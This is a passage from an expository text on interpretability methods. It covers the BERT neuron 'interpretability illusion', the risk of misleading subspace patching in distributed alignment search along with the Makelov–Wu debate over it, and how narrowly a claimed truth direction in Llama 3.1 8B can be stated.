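Smolensky's subtraction is essentially a difference of means, and it has the same weakness as Noël's contrasts between prompts, because it keeps everything that differs between the two sides. Two coffee vectors with a low cosine could still share a component that means coffee in any container. The dispute is therefore partly empirical, since one can isolate the common component, copy it from one context to another, and test whether the model uses it in the same way. Feucht and colleagues did this for arithmetic when they copied the result of a sum into a question about months. Their success in one model favours shared parts for that task, but it is not evidence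 about truth or refusal.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed in 2000 that content lies in the relations between activations, not in their coordinates. On this view, two networks represent colours alike if they place the same colours close together and the same colours far apart. This gives a philosophical reason to compare separately trained models with representational similarity analysis or CKA. The proposal suits a single model less well, because rotating the activations preserves every relation between them but changes what the later layers compute from them.

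The question may also have more than one kind of answer. Mallory argues that a network can contain several vehicles of representation in several formats (*Formats of representation in large language models*). If so, a model could represent truth as a direction in one part and in a different format in another.

### A fixed direction with a changing meaning

A direction can stay the same while its apparent meaning changes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT's last layer by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels were about characters taking objects out of bags and pockets. The neuron's direction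 is the same in all three datasets, with a cosine of 1, so comparing directions could not have revealed the change in apparent meaning.

Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons but in only 14% of randomly chosen lists, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. For random directions the figure was 82%, about the same as for neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT clusters similar sentences. The most extreme sentences along almost any direction tend to be neighbours, so they have something in common. Each dataset also fills a different region of the space.

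They therefore distinguish concepts with a global direction, concepts whose direction is meaningful only within one dataset, and local concepts, which form clusters without any direction. To look for global directions, they checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Depending on the dataset, 22.7% to 29.6% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets. If the datasets were independent, we would expect about 0.5%, so some global directions probably exist, but most trends don't extend to every dataset.

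The same caution applies to SAE entries, which researchers often label by reading their top examples. Researchers should test a label from one dataset on another before using it to claim that a feature is stable.

### When patching succeeds for the wrong reason

Tests that intervene on the model can mislead too. Subspace patching, which distributed alignment search relies on, copies an activation's position along a direction v from prompt A into prompt B:

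new activation = h_B + ((h_A − h_B)·v) v

Even if patching along v changes the output as though the feature had changed, v may not carry the feature. Makelov and colleagues show that v can be a mixture of two unrelated directions: a disconnected one, which varies with the feature but doesn't affect the output, and a dormant one, which can affect the output but normally doesn't vary. Patching along the mixture transfers the variation from the disconnected direction to the dormant one, and this changes the output.

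Their example adds a third hidden unit to the two-unit network above. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. So x seems to reach the output through the third unit. But patching the component along (0.71, 0.71, 0) from the x = 5 run into the x = 1 run changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, as it would if the network stored x along that direction.

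To find a real case, they tested GPT-2 on unfinished sentences that mention two people, one of whom then gives something to the other. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, the missing last word is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes which name came first. They searched the feedforward part of layer 8, which earlier work had found to play no significant role in this task, and the residual stream after that layer. In the table, 100% means that the patch removed the model's average preference for the correct name.

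| What was copied between prompts | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feedforward activation | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The whole feedforward activation includes the direction found by the search, but copying the whole activation slightly helped the model. The rest of the activation normally cancels whatever the direction contributes. The direction in the residual stream easily passes the same check.

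In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue first that the third unit of the example network would also fail the check. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector has only 20% of the original effect.

The 20% figure comes from leaving the vector at its reduced length. The patching formula assumes a vector of length one, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the full effect. But rescaling does the same for the supposedly illusory direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The check therefore doesn't distinguish between the two directions here, which supports the reply's broader point. Wu and colleagues add that the network can be described as computing x − x + x, with the signal copied in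 two ways. Makelov and colleagues had noted that rotating the hidden units makes the two directions exchange roles. They say that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

The second objection is about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure, since their own studies often reach much higher figures, such as 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a direction that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

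Both teams accept the numbers but disagree about whether a pathway that normally cancels out is part of how the model works. The cancellation should count against the claim that the model uses a direction, because the model's behaviour on real inputs doesn't depend on that pathway. Patching the whole component is a simple way to check whether it does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that such tests also assume that different variables occupy separate activations. This may not be true of real models.

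At least three-quarters of the dimensions in GPT-2's feedforward activations are disconnected, so separate searches in two contexts could each find a direction with a different disconnected component. The cosine similarity between the two directions would then be low even if the part the model uses were the same in both.

### Rewriting "the model has a truth direction"

The results of Poulis and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B allow a much narrower claim than "the model has a truth direction":

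A linear probe trained on true and false sums at layer 25 of the released version of Llama 3.1 8B separates true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96, where chance is 0.5. The statements are short, with no question or conversation before them. Probes do not always transfer this well. A probe trained on statements that count two cities scores 0.57 on statements that count five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scores 0.82.

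The score of 0.82 is an important control because it shows that truth was still readable where the other probe failed. Under this wording, one direction reads truth in two subjects, but truth need not have the same direction in both. Showing that it does would require fitting a direction on each subject and comparing the cosine between them with a split-half ceiling for each subject and a baseline from scrambled labels.

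The wording also does not imply that the model uses this direction. To claim that, a researcher would have to show that the model's answers depend on the values that real statements produce along it. The existing steering result for a general truth direction in the same model gives little reason to expect that they do.

Extending the claim to conversations would require testing the fixed probe after many different conversations, on questions about their topics and on unrelated facts. Meta released only one training run of this model, so a claim about training runs can't be made for it. That would require a model family with several runs, such as Pythia.

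An abstract is too short to include all of this, but it can still be accurate: "At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, one direction separates true from false in sums and in simple statements about cities."
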